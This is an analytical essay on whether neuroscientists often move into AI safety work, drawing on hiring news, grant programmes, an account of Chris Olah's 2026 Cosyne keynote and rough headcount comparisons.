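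Newspapers and websites have described much more hiring. In *Now hiring*, Jones (2025) called neuroscientist "the hottest job at AI companies". Her main example is Aldo Battista, who left New York University for Meta in September 2025. He had studied how the brain chooses between options, such as what to have for dinner, and at Meta he works on the neural networks that recommend social media posts. He likes seeing immediately whether a small change makes people like the algorithm more.

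Battista's move shows that neuroscientists can get jobs in AI, but his job isn't in AI safety. A recommendation system that holds people's attention better might worry a safety researcher. Jones also gives energy efficiency and interpretability as reasons for companies to want neuroscientists, but only interpretability has much to do with safety. A researcher at OpenAI told her that companies were recruiting fewer traditional computer science graduates and looking more widely, partly because they were running out of experienced AI developers. She doesn't report how many neuroscientists these companies have hired.

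Grants can let neuroscientists work on AI safety without changing employer. One possible source is the Amaranth Foundation, where Mineault works. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, invites proposals that use neuroscience or neurotechnology to make AI safer. It suggests training models to match brain activity and building simplified "lo-fi" simulations of human thought. It also welcomes proposals for brain-computer interfaces that would help people keep up with powerful AI.

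Nine of the ten affiliations on its list of past projects are universities or research institutes, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, University College London and Washington University. Neuroscientists with such grants can start working on AI safety in their own laboratories, with their own students and equipment. A count of only the staff of AI companies and safety organisations will miss them. But the field gains little if a laboratory relabels the brain-computer interface it was already building as safety work.

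### Olah's appeal at Cosyne

The most direct attempt to recruit neuroscientists was Chris Olah's opening keynote at Cosyne in Lisbon in 2026. The main public account is *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, in which one attendee reconstructs the talk from notes taken in the dark. Olah had asked the organisers not to post a recording, so the details are hard to check.

Olah spoke by video link to a conference with 1,366 attendees. He began by saying he wouldn't give a normal keynote, because the world had "two to three years" to influence how AI turned out. He listed his worries, including misaligned AI, new weapons, authoritarian governments strengthened by AI, harm to mental health, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral concern. He then described recent interpretability research and repeatedly told the audience that, as neuroscientists, they could help.

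His first main reason was that language models and brains are both networks of neurons, so some of the same tools apply. His second was that language models are easier to study, so anyone who can't understand one probably won't understand the brain either. Near the end he showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi and his family fleeing Europe in 1939, and said he felt a kinship with Fermi.

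The attendee thought Olah's talk was poorly received. The audience applauded a hostile question, and people posted jokes about the talk in the conference's public chat. At a dinner afterwards, another guest found the jokes unkind because Olah had seemed stressed.

The attendee largely accepted Olah's technical points but thought he had misjudged the audience. Ten years ago, neuroscience attracted both people who wanted to understand intelligence and people who wanted to understand brains. Since then, many of the first group have left for AI, where there is far more money. Those who stayed are more likely to care about animals and brains for their own sake. The attendee said they were more interested in the intelligence of worms than in superhuman intelligence.

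If that explanation is right, the neuroscientists who are easiest to persuade have already left, and each further one will take more effort to recruit. Falling grants could change this by making even committed brain scientists look for other work. The mood in the hall is also a poor measure of how many people were persuaded. A few may have written to Anthropic the next morning without telling anyone there, and even a handful of good researchers would help a safety team a lot.

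### Two fractions with the same people on top

The claim that "neuroscientists often go into AI safety" can mean that many safety researchers trained in neuroscience, or that many neuroscientists become safety researchers. The first proportion is the number of people who have made the move divided by the number of safety researchers, and the second is the same number divided by the much larger number of neuroscientists.

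MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers around the start of 2024. The Society for Neuroscience represents at least 37,000 researchers and clinicians, according to Briefly's summary of press coverage, *As funding falters, young brain scientists rethink careers in research*, and this serves as a rough figure for the number of neuroscientists. The table compares possible numbers of neuroscientists moving into AI safety with these two totals.

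| People who moved | Share of 500 safety researchers | Share of 37,000 neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 5% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 1.4% |

Lindsey, Ganguli, Kirchner, Shai and Helm-Burger account for the first row. The real number of neuroscientists in AI safety must be higher, since five people with public profiles can't be all of them, but nobody has shown whether it is closer to 25 or 100. The last row is an upper limit. Even if every technical safety researcher in early 2024 had been a neuroscientist, they would have equalled only 1.4% of the society's total.

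Both totals are rough. The society's total includes clinicians and leaves out neuroscientists who never joined, and the safety field has probably grown since MATS made its estimate. If there are now 2,000 technical safety researchers and 5% of them trained in neuroscience, those 100 people would still be only about 0.3% of neuroscientists.

Neuroscience is a much larger field than AI safety, so a move too small to notice in neuroscience could noticeably enlarge AI safety. If 14 people from Cosyne had taken up Olah's appeal, they would have been 1% of the conference but nearly 3% of a field of 500. People who run safety organisations can therefore be right that neuroscientists are an important source of recruits, even if a neuroscience professor is also right that students hardly ever go into safety.

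A neuroscientist thinking of moving most needs to know what share of those who seriously try succeed, and neither fraction measures this. Suppose 25 people have succeeded. The success rate is 50% if 50 tried, but only 2.5% if 1,000 tried. Both cases belong in the same row of the table, and both would produce the same 25 encouraging biographies.

More success stories wouldn't help tell these cases apart, because companies list people on their websites only after hiring them. The stories can show that a route exists and roughly what it involves, such as learning to program first or taking a fellowship. To estimate the odds, someone would have to follow a whole group of neuroscientists who applied, including those who gave up.

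MATS could measure much of this with its own records. It received 429 applications for a single programme in 2023–24. If it published applicants' fields of study with its admission decisions, neuroscientists could compare their acceptance rate with that of physicists or computer scientists. A follow-up of all applicants a few years later, including those it rejected, would show how many from each field had found work in AI safety.
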